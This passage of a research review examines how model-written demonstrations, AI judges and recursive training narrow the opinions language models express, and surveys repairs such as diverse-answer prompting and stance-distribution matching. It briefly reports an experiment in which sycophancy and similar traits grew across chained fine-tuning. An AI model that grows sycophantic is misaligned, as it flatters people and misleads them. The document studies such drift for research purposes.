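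This experiment compares two sets of principles. Both models learned from a model's judgments about harmlessness, so it can't show whether those judgments narrowed opinion more than human judgments would have. It also can't separate the effects of the two halves of Constitutional AI, because the new principles guided both the revision of answers and the choice between them. The researchers didn't measure how many views an answer presented or whether either model could argue for a view on request. The public constitution's emphasis on all sides might have improved coverage, but a rise in refusals would have reduced it.

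### Human labels against model labels

The clearest test of model-written labels would be to have people and a judge model label the same pairs of answers, train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and compare the opinions the two copies express. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Several studies are similar, but each lacks an essential part of this design.

Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of HH-RLHF, which has human labels, and UltraFeedback, which has model labels, is the closest to a direct test of how the two kinds of label differ. On abortion, training with either kind left stances roughly where the demonstrations had put them. But the two datasets also had different prompts and answers, and the paired answers in both rarely disagreed. The result therefore gives little evidence of how human and model raters would choose between answers that took different positions.

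*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compares models before and after alignment with human or AI feedback. The researchers simulated groups of people by giving each model many different prompts, or by making its word choices more random. In one test, each simulated person twice named the color they associated with a word. If answers differ more between people than between one person's two answers, the group contains distinct points of view. The other test asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, to estimate whether the answers reflected more than one concept of a finch.

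Aligned models generally showed less of this diversity than their unaligned counterparts, and no model matched people on the color test. But four of the five pairs used AI feedback and one used human feedback. The researchers dropped the unaligned model in the human-feedback pair, a base version of Llama, because too many of its answers were invalid, so the study has no before-and-after comparison for human feedback.

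Some of the remaining pairs also differed in more than their preference training. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr, for example, started from the same base model, but different developers fine-tuned them. The subject matter is also only loosely related to political opinion. The closest test asked which politicians were similar. People disagreed more about politicians than about animals, but the models generally failed to reproduce this pattern.

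Murthy and colleagues classify the DPO version of Tülu 2 as a model trained on AI feedback. In the persona experiments by Liu, Diab and Fried, Tülu 2 models took the requested side more often after DPO than after training on demonstrations alone, so model-written preference labels seem to have made those models better at expressing a view on request.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They fine-tuned seven models separately on ratings from different groups, such as liberals and conservatives or women and men. The choice of group changed scores for toxicity and emotional awareness by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

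How the researchers handled disagreement also mattered, since training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Human feedback is therefore not a single standard, and a fair comparison with a model's labels would need to specify which people gave the ratings and whether the training preserved their disagreements. Ali and colleagues did not include labels from a model or measure political opinions.

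The Community Alignment dataset makes a clean experiment feasible because it records many people's choices among candidate answers that express different values. Researchers could ask a judge model to choose among the same answers, train one copy of a model on the judge's choices and another on the people's, and then measure all three kinds of loss in each copy. A third copy, trained only on the human majority's choices, would show how much of any difference comes from discarding disagreement rather than from using a model as the judge.

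### The evidence for each channel

In the table, "direct" means researchers trained on this kind of model-written data and measured the property itself. "Indirect" means they used a looser measure, changed several things at once, or trained on data that only resembles what a model would write. Direct evidence can point to a small effect or a gain.

| Channel | Narrower default stance | Lower perspective coverage | Weaker steerability |
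|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written demonstrations | Direct: students' stances moved toward those in the demonstrations, in one case toward a mostly neutral default | Indirect: repeated answers became more alike in meaning; coverage within one answer is untested | Indirect: one-sided demonstrations weakened it, but no model had written the opinions |
| Critique and revision under written principles | Indirect: different principles led to more refusals, but they also changed the preference labels | Untested | Untested |
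| Model-written preference labels | Direct: mostly small shifts, away from neutrality; indirect evidence of large shifts when rule-based labels always reward one side | Indirect: preference training made repeated answers more alike; coverage within one answer is untested | Direct: Tülu 2 became easier to steer; indirect evidence of a loss when rule-based labels always reward one side |

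## What happens to each kind of diversity when models train their successors?

A loss of diversity that seems tolerable after one round of training could grow over several, because each new model can write demonstrations or judge answers for the next. How much it grows depends on whether a model passes on its trained weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), the text it generates, or its judgments.

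### A small preference, repeated

Suppose each generation starts from the finished previous model, and the penalty applies to movement away from that model instead of the original one. Each round then multiplies the current odds of view A over view B by e^(βΔ), as in the formula for a single round. If β and the reward gap Δ stay fixed,

odds after n generations = starting odds × e^(nβΔ)

Five rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 5. In the earlier example, the human raters' gap is log 1.5, so five generations at β = 1 turn even odds into about 7.6 to 1 for A, or 88.4%. The more uniform judge's gap is log 19, so even odds become 361 to 1, or 99.7%, after only two generations.

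Restarting every generation from the same base model prevents this only if the developer also stops training on the previous model's answers. If the base model first learns to imitate those answers perfectly, it starts where the previous model ended, and the odds multiply as before.

Developers can also add fresh human writing to the training examples. The table assumes that β is 1, that human authors are evenly split between A and B, and that each model reproduces the mix of views in its examples before the judge's preferences shift that mix.

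| What each generation starts from | Reward gap | A after 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model | log 1.5 | 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% | near 100% |
| The previous model's answers, with 10% human examples | log 1.5 | 60% | 68.3% | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| The previous model's answers, with 50% human examples | log 1.5 | 60% | 64.7% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| The previous model's answers, with 50% human examples | log 19 | 95% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
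| The same evenly split base model | log 1.5 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The same evenly split base model | log 19 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Human examples put a ceiling on the drift, but with a decisive judge the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters.

The judge may also change between rounds. Two judges that lean equally far in opposite directions cancel out if they take turns. A model that judges itself can become one-sided faster than it would with a fixed reward gap. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes repeated rounds of the extreme case described earlier, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for it. At β = 1, each round squares the odds, so a model that starts at 60-40 reaches 99.8% in four rounds. If the gap between the two answers' rewards stayed fixed at log 1.5, the model would reach 88.4%.

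### How each loss passes to the next model

A narrow default is the easiest of the three losses to inherit, because a developer who generates training data with ordinary prompts gets the model's default answers. Coverage across answers can fall even if no judge prefers one view. If a model expresses a view in 4% of its answers and its successor learns from 50 of them, there is a 13% chance that none contains the view. The generated text then can't bring the view back, although a base model that still produces it might. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that generated data tends to cut off less common perspectives, and that the loss compounds with each round.

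Coverage within one answer depends less on chance. If the model always surveys the same views, every training example includes all of them, and more examples won't add the views the model leaves out.

Steerability depends on different examples, those in which somebody asks for a particular view and gets it. It also affects what the developer can collect for the next model, since the developer can ask a steerable model for a missing view.

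### Political lean over ten and twenty generations

Two experiments on repeated training measured something close to opinion. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 news articles drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Over ten generations, each model wrote the articles that trained the next, and a classifier labelled the articles' political leaning.

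Right-leaning articles made up 53.7% of the first fine-tuned model's output and 67.6% by the sixth generation. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so the right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones. By the tenth generation, much of the text was incoherent. The researchers had the models generate text deterministically, which may have favored the framing that was already most likely.

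Keeping 10% real articles in each round held the right-leaning share to about 42% in the tenth generation. But when the real articles were all centrist, the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Human data evidently protects a view only if it includes that view. In the final version, published in December 2025, Wang and colleagues also report simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, so larger samples alone may not prevent it.

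GPT-2's drift to the right does not seem to be general. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) used tweets by US senators and varied the share of left-wing tweets in the human data from 0% to 100%. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of one of four small base models on a growing pool of human and generated tweets. Strong leans in either direction shrank, a moderate left lean grew, and a moderate right lean became a left lean.

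The spread of positions narrowed from both ends, which the average lean does not show. Neutral tweets became more common, extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing tweets became rarer, and moderate tweets on each side kept roughly the same share. Nobody rewarded neutrality in this experiment, so imitation alone was enough to change the mix of positions.

One possible explanation comes from research on how languages change as people learn them from one another. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe a 2007 proof that a chain of idealized learners, each learning from the previous one's output, converges on whatever the learners expected before they saw any data. If language models behave similarly, each restart from a base model brings back that model's own leanings. The senators' tweets fit this idea, since all three patterns could result from a drift toward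 one point somewhat left of center, but Kovač and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Carrying the weights over or starting again

The calculation predicts that a fixed preference will accumulate when weights carry over and stop accumulating after a restart. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested both cases. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or cynicism about human nature, then trained each generation on the previous one's output. A judge model scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100.

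Traits mostly persisted or faded when training used supervised fine-tuning and restarted each time. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 trials. In the chat experiments, growth usually disappeared when the researchers repeated a run with new random seeds.

Preference training with DPO gave a different result. The researchers always marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model, and in the one exception it stopped after the second cycle. This matches the prediction well, although the preferences came from a fixed rule rather than a judge.

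In the chains that carried weights over from one model to the next, word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew stronger. A model can therefore move toward one outlook while its wording becomes more varied, and measuring variety in wording would not reveal the change. These results cover only the strength of a trait on 12 questions, not the range of opinions a model expresses.

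No published experiment seems to have repeated preference training on a model's own labels and measured its opinions. *DIVE* (2025), a method for repeated self-improvement, is based on the premise that preference learning reduces variety and that the loss accumulates over rounds. To counter this, it chooses training examples from all earlier rounds as well as the latest, but it does not deal with opinions. Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions during a model's preference training, but not from one model to its successor.

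Restarting also doesn't remove a bias that is in the text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on professional biographies for five rounds. The model's associations between gender and occupation grew stronger both when weights carried over between rounds and when each round restarted.

In one chain where each model started from its predecessor's weights, a broader score for social bias rose from 0.51 to 0.65 after the first round of training on generated text, while the general knowledge score barely changed. By the fifth round, the bias score had reached 1.02, double its starting level, and the knowledge score had fallen by about a quarter. A developer who watched only general performance would have noticed the problem late. However, the score on a separate test of gender stereotypes ended slightly below its starting level.

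Guo and colleagues found a comparable loss in wording and grammar. Even though they restarted two 7-billion-parameter models from their base versions in each of ten generations, rare forms disappeared before common ones. Filtering the generated passages for usefulness in tasks such as question answering preserved a systematic link between grammar and meaning, while discarding passages at random did not. A filter can apparently protect a property it selects for, which suggests developers who want to keep rare views would have to select for them.

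### When models learn from one another

Most developers train on text from several models, and a second model might supply what the first lacks. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025), three small models specialized in different sets of science or mathematics questions and then trained for 15 generations on data that could include one another's output. When half the data was model-generated, the models improved on tasks they had not specialized in, but their performance became more alike. The researchers measured prediction error on these tasks and mentioned convergence on certain viewpoints only as a possibility.

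In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or 16 models, which then trained on their pooled output for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over all ten, and the best number of models kept rising when they extended one experiment to 20 rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text helped, but less than using more models did.

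In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight small models from their base weights on a shared pool of text for five generations, and varied one model's share of the pool from an equal part to 90%. Increasing that model's share never brought the other models closer to its way of writing than equal shares did. At 90%, the whole group's style changed more slowly.

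The change in style came mainly from the penalties that Liu and Han's text generator applied to repeated words. Common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand with the penalties, but became more common without them. Filling half the pool with human text reduced the drift by 42% without changing its direction. These results don't concern opinion, but a developer who finds that successive models are losing a view should check how the text was sampled before concluding that the model that wrote it is the cause.

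Liu and Han suggest that models converge on a dominant model only if its influence can build up, for example in weights that carry over. Vu and colleagues did carry weights over, which may be why their models became more alike.

### Has diversity fallen in released models?

Comparisons of successive public models give mixed results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that measured values cluster more tightly in later GPT, Qwen and Llama models, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reports that the variety of factual claims in models' outputs has generally increased. Both findings could be true, because a model can draw on more facts while expressing a narrower set of values. Neither comparison isolates the effect of model-written data, since developers also changed the models' size, human data and training methods.

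### Can a steerable model keep other views available?

Steerability arguably matters more over generations than the other two kinds of diversity. A model with a narrow default stance can still write varied training data if it follows requests for other views. Its successor can learn a wider default from that data and, if it also learns to follow such requests, can write varied data for the next model. A model that can't express the other views can't pass them on, so the developer has to find them elsewhere.

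Suppose a model gives view A in 99.7% of its default answers and view B in the rest. A developer asks it for equal numbers of speeches for A and for B. If the model follows every request for A and 95% of the requests for B, and otherwise argues for A, then B makes up 47.5% of the new data. If it follows only 5% of the requests for B, B's share is 2.5%. The narrow default barely affects the new data in either case, because every request specifies which view to argue for.

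*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* provides the best support for the argument, because it succeeded in getting diverse answers from one model by asking for them, but its experiment covered only one round. Kovač and colleagues provide indirect evidence over 20 generations. They trained models on a mixture of Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs, and used a separate instruction to request each kind of text. They then tested which properties of the human data predicted losses of quality and variety. They found 21 significant effects, and in only three of them did a property of one kind of text predict losses in another.

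Text written on request for opposing sides may not stay as separate as text from different websites. A tweet differs from an encyclopedia entry in form as well as content, while two speeches about immigration may differ only in their position. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training on ordinary questions weakened a model's response to explicit requests, so the separation can fail.

The argument also depends on each model passing on nearly all of its steerability. If a model follows 95% of requests for B and each successor keeps 90% of the previous model's success rate, the fifth successor follows only 56%. B's share of the requested data would then be 28%, even though every developer asked for an even split.

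Quality could decline as well. If the requested speeches are repetitive or stereotyped, a successor trained on them would learn the stereotype as if it were the view. Counting the examples that support each side would not reveal this problem.

Balanced examples also don't change the judge's preference. A successor trained on an even mix starts near 50-50, but a judge with a gap of log 19 would still move it to 95% towards the side it prefers. The benefit is that the next generation can start near 50-50 again. Even that may be optimistic, because Liu, Xu and colleagues found that teachers could pass on political leanings through answers to mathematics problems.

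Besides steering the current model, developers can also get other views from old base models, saved human-written text, and new text they pay people to write. As long as these sources remain available, a loss of steerability in one generation need not be permanent. Old models and text are less useful for newer controversies. For those, a developer needs either people who hold the various positions or a model that can work out what those people would say. Even a very steerable model will write only the positions somebody thinks to request, unless a general request for diverse answers happens to produce the rest.

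## Can each kind of loss be repaired, and does repairing one restore the others?

The easiest repair is a general request for diverse answers, because it needs no further training. It also helps to show whether training has removed a view or only hidden it. Because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, a view that reappears when a user rewords the request was still in the model.

### Asking for several answers at once

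*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompt of this kind. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The paper argues that a heavily post-trained model tends to give the single most likely response to any request. When the request is for one joke, that response is a particular joke, but when it is for five jokes with probabilities, the response is a spread of jokes that should resemble the spread the base model learned.

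The test used poems written by versions of Tülu 3 70B from successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4% for variety of meaning. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after training on demonstrations and 10.8% after DPO. When asked for several poems with their probabilities, it scored about 30% at both stages. After DPO, asking for several poems kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% when asking for one. Changing the prompt therefore recovered much of the variety that seemed lost. The remaining third may be gone, a better prompt might recover it, or it may have been incoherent text that isn't worth recovering.

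Asking for probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking only for all the answers works about as well or better. In one comparison on simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those answers when asked for up to 100, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why variety might be hidden rather than erased. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives the text a higher probability. In the notation used earlier, this bias raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + aβ, where a is the strength of the bias, which they estimated at about 0.57. Taken at face value, with β = 1, that would turn a 60-40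 split between two equally good answers into 65-35, so the rarer answer wouldn't disappear. Human preference labels can therefore narrow a model's answers too, even when raters have no view on the issue.

None of these tests used contested opinions. The closest was a simulation of people deciding how much to give to a charity, and the new prompt brought the simulated donations closer to real ones. The best evidence on opinions and values comes from experiments described earlier. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values brought back many traditional ones, and giving models sets of values sampled from human comments brought their moral verdicts much closer to people's. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the language a model thinks in also widens the range of values in its answers.

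A repair made through a prompt affects only the answers to that prompt. Someone who asks whether immigration should be reduced, without using that prompt, still gets the model's default stance. The probabilities a model writes down may also differ from those it assigns to the same options when it answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures this difference for the opinions of particular groups. For example, a model might write that half of a group favors reducing immigration, yet answer "yes" every time it answers for that group.

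### What a prompt may not bring back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety in Olmo 3 "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the weights. Their evidence supports only a narrower claim, that suppressing the model's written reasoning didn't restore variety. They didn't ask the model for several answers at once, so their result doesn't conflict with the result on poems.

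*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides better evidence that prompting does not recover all the lost variety. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the paper's method restores some of a post-trained model's layers to their state in the base model. The researchers gave the ordinary and restored models the same request for several answers with probabilities, and collected 128 answers per question from each. In all three model families, the restored models gave the most varied answers and remained accurate. These were again factual questions with many right answers, so we don't know how much variety of opinion remains lost after prompting.

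Neither approach can recover a view that the base model never learned. Majer and colleagues note that a rarer perspective may be missing either because the model doesn't encode it or because the model encodes it but doesn't generate it. Only new data will help in the first case.

### Setting the mix of default stances

To change what users see without a special prompt, a developer has to change the default itself. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, q, and penalizes the model for departing from it. The training objective becomes

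E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ q)

The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for diverging from the starting model. The third term is the new penalty, where p is the mix of perspectives in the model's answers and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger.

The researchers prove that adding a target changes only how often each perspective appears. Suppose ordinary reward training makes a restrictionist answer about wages three times as likely as one about culture. Adding the target may make restrictionist answers more common overall, but those about wages will still be three times as likely as those about culture. The developer therefore keeps the benefits of reward training within each perspective, but the method can't restore arguments that reward training has made rare within a perspective.

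A second theorem gives the final mix. The share of each perspective s is proportional to

p₀(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

where p₀ is the mix that ordinary reward training would produce. Take the earlier example of a judge with a reward gap of log 19 in favor of view A, a model that starts at 50-50 and an even target. At β = 5, ordinary training would give A more than 99.9% of the time. With η = 1, the target lowers that to 92%, and with η = 0.1, to 57%. As β grows without limit, A's share approaches 95% in the first case and stays at about 57% in the second. View B never disappears, but a weak penalty protects very little of it.

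Estimating the mix for every question would take too many samples, so Dierking and colleagues pooled the questions that concern a given value. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, identified those questions and rated each answer on a seven-point scale between two poles. The researchers then compared the combined ratings with the target. A model could therefore meet an even target by always favoring the individual on questions about work and always favoring the group on questions about family. The researchers consider a pooled target more natural because it doesn't require a model to change its answer each time someone repeats a question. But people who all ask the same question might still all get answers that favor the same side.

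The preliminary test trained a version of Llama 3 8B in two runs, each rewarding one side of one cultural value and setting a target mix for another. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while divergence from the target mix for the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. These results suggest that training can favor one side of one value while moving another value closer to a target mix. However, neither run reached its target, and the same judge guided the training and measured the result.

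In the second run, most of the improvement came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, because the target gave neutrality no weight. The judge's neutral category includes answers that seriously consider both sides, so the repair may have reduced perspective coverage within individual answers. The researchers did not measure this, and they leave the effect on steerability to future work.

A developer could take the target mix of opinions from a survey. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains on data that records how people's values are distributed on every question. The developer would then have to decide whom to survey instead of which mix is right.

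### Rewarding an answer for covering more views

Before researchers trained single models to present several views, *Modular Pluralism* (2024) obtained the views from separate models. It fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each "community" model comments on a question, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways. For Overton pluralism, it summarizes them all. For steerable pluralism, it selects the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on it. For distributional pluralism, it calculates answer probabilities for each comment separately, then averages them, weighting each community by its share of the population.

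The system improved all three kinds of pluralism. Coverage of a reference list of values rose by 68.5% on average. When ChatGPT had to predict the most common survey answer of a named group, its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. On a set of moral scenarios, the distance between the system's answers and the target distribution was 16.1% lower than with the strongest alternative. But each gain came from a different procedure, so the results don't show that repairing one loss repairs another. The larger model's weights also stay the same. The added views come from separate community models, and a developer can add another one once somebody notices that a view is missing.

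A later method, *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), has a model generate personas and their perspectives instead. Its answer distributions diverged from people's by 8.4% to 26.4% less than those of *Modular Pluralism*, which is a gain in distributional pluralism only.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained single models to present several perspectives without being asked. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset that pairs everyday situations with about 218,000 values, rights and duties written by a model and reviewed by people. They rewrote these as perspectives, removed near-duplicates and made sure every situation had at least five distinct ones. Another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote about 16,000 demonstrations that list perspectives and then summarize them. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 examples.

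The reward gives up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives the answer covers, up to 0.3 for perspectives that differ from one another, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. A small semantic similarity model matches each generated perspective with at most one reference, so a single vague sentence can't count as several views.

Without the second part, answers kept getting longer, because the model could raise its coverage score by adding more text. When distinctness had as much weight as coverage, one model's coverage score on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7. Perspectives can evidently become more distinct while matching fewer of the references.

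The table compares the largest model trained in the paper with three alternatives. The first score, out of 100, estimates how well an answer expresses the reference perspectives. The other scores use questions from OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of human raters.

| Model | Reference perspectives | OvertonBench, all questions | OvertonBench, political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 | 0.265 |
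| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 | 0.376 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 | 0.318 |

Training made the small model better than GPT-5.4 at matching perspectives like those it had learned from, but not at representing the participants in OvertonBench. On political questions, training raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.343 to 0.387, but raised that of a Qwen model of the same size only from 0.258 to 0.273.

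Model-written data still increased one kind of diversity here, the coverage of perspectives within a single answer. Models wrote the reference perspectives and the demonstrations, and another model scored the answers. Fu and colleagues did not measure the models' stance distributions or steerability. A model that has learned to survey perspectives whenever it answers might do so even when a user wants a speech for one side.

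### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning, a training method that Sorensen and colleagues built on their Spectrum Suite tasks, aims to improve a model's ability to adapt to examples in the prompt.

1. The researchers choose a task with many valid outputs, such as one person's answers to a survey. They write a short description, followed by the questions and answers in random order.
2. A base model predicts each answer in turn. Training adjusts the weights according to its errors on the answers, and ignores its predictions of the description and the questions.
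3. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers leave out the description. They then don't count the first answer either, since the model had no description to work from.
4. They go through the roughly 39,000 sequences only once, which limits memorization.

Suppose a sequence describes a survey about immigration. Before the first answer, the model has no information about the respondent, so it does best by matching each option's probability to how often people choose it. This is practice in distributional pluralism. By the fifth answer, it has evidence about this person, and it practices steering by shifting its probabilities to fit that evidence without becoming too certain.

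Sorensen and colleagues tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on tasks from sources they had kept out of training. In steering, the new models gave better probabilities than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other, though their accuracy was usually about the same. In matching a target distribution, they beat the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost one. On the multinational opinion survey, the new Gemma's answers diverged from people's by 0.077, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the ordinary post-trained one. Given only a task description, the new Gemma produced an average of 40.5 distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the better of the other two Gemma versions.

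The table compares variants of Spectrum Tuning, with results averaged across the three model families. Steering error is relative to the standard version, and lower is better for both steering error and divergence.

| Version | Steering error | Divergence from target distribution | Distinct valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary post-trained model | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 |
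| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the post-trained model | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 |
| Training on only the first answer in each sequence | 1.03 | 0.067 | 37.9 |
| Training on only the last answer in each sequence | 1.02 | 0.103 | 17.1 |

Spectrum Tuning worked almost as well on models that had already been through ordinary post-training as on base models, so it repairs losses as well as preventing them, at least on these measures.

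Despite these gains, the new models generally performed worse than the ordinary post-trained versions on standard ability tests, and about as well as their base models. In a human evaluation of open-ended chat requests, the new Gemma model gave more usable, distinct answers than both other versions on one set of prompts. On another set, it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored instructions such as a limit of five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may eventually need separate models for giving one best answer and for covering many.

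The experiments did not measure how many views a single answer contains. The steering tests asked models to infer a person's outlook from examples, so it is still unknown whether a user who asked for a restrictionist speech would get a better one.

### Does one repair carry over to the others?

Training on only the last answer gives a model practice in using a person's earlier answers, but none in answering from a description alone. The resulting models steered nearly as well as the standard version but produced fewer than half as many distinct valid outputs, and they matched target distributions less well than the base models. Practice in steering alone was therefore not enough to repair the other two losses.

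Training on only the first answer seems to have helped with all three kinds of loss, but the steering result is weak evidence because training on a small set of ordinary ability tasks in the same format also brought the steering error to 1.03. The base models probably had most of the skill already and only needed to learn the format. A better test would take models that have lost their steerability and train them only on first answers.

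Recognition retraining, described earlier, is the clearest case of repairing one loss without repairing another, because it restored steerability but left most defaults one-sided. A steerable model can also supply missing views for other repairs, if someone asks for them.

Most researchers measured only the loss they were trying to repair, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Default stances or distribution | Coverage | Steerability |
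|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for several answers | Ordinary default unchanged | More varied answers to one request; little tested on opinions | Not tested |
| Stance-distribution matching | Closer to the target in two runs | Not tested; fewer neutral answers in one run | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning for Overton pluralism | Not tested | Higher within one answer | Not tested |
| Modular Pluralism | Closer to target distributions | Higher within one answer | Better, using a separate procedure |
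| Spectrum Tuning | Closer to target distributions | Higher across answers; not tested within one | Better from examples; not tested with requests for a view |
| Recognition retraining | Mostly still one-sided | Not tested | Largely restored |

### When a judge model defines diversity

Two of these remedies rely on a model to judge what counts as a perspective. In stance-distribution matching, a model judges which side each answer takes. In reinforcement learning for Overton pluralism, a model produced the list of perspectives, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor the values of majority groups. Spectrum Tuning and the community models in *Modular Pluralism* rely less on such judgments because much of their data records what people wrote or chose.

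Suppose the reference list for the immigration question contains only "reduce it" and "don't reduce it". An answer that presents both gets full marks for coverage and distinctness. Adding a third view, that immigration should be reduced only until there is more housing, doesn't change the score, so training gives the model no reason to include it, and the developer sees 100% coverage without it. A scale between two poles has a similar problem, because the housing view would score near the middle, where a judge can't distinguish it from neutrality or mild support for a reduction.

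Classification errors can also distort the mix. If a judge misreads 20% of restrictionist answers as favoring immigration but makes no mistakes in the other direction, a model that appears to match a 50-50 target actually gives restrictionist answers 62.5% of the time.

Judges can disagree widely. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts support or oppose particular values, on a scale from −10 to 10. The highest and lowest ratings of a text differed by 7.1 points on average, and in 48% of cases the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. When the models compared texts with one another instead, the 48% fell to 29% and agreement with human labels improved. A developer who switched judges could therefore get a different mix of opinions from the same target.

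Using comparisons would make the signal more consistent but wouldn't add views missing from the list. To include those views, developers could build the list from statements that people write and vote on, as OvertonBench does, and have people who hold each view check whether the trained model represents it.
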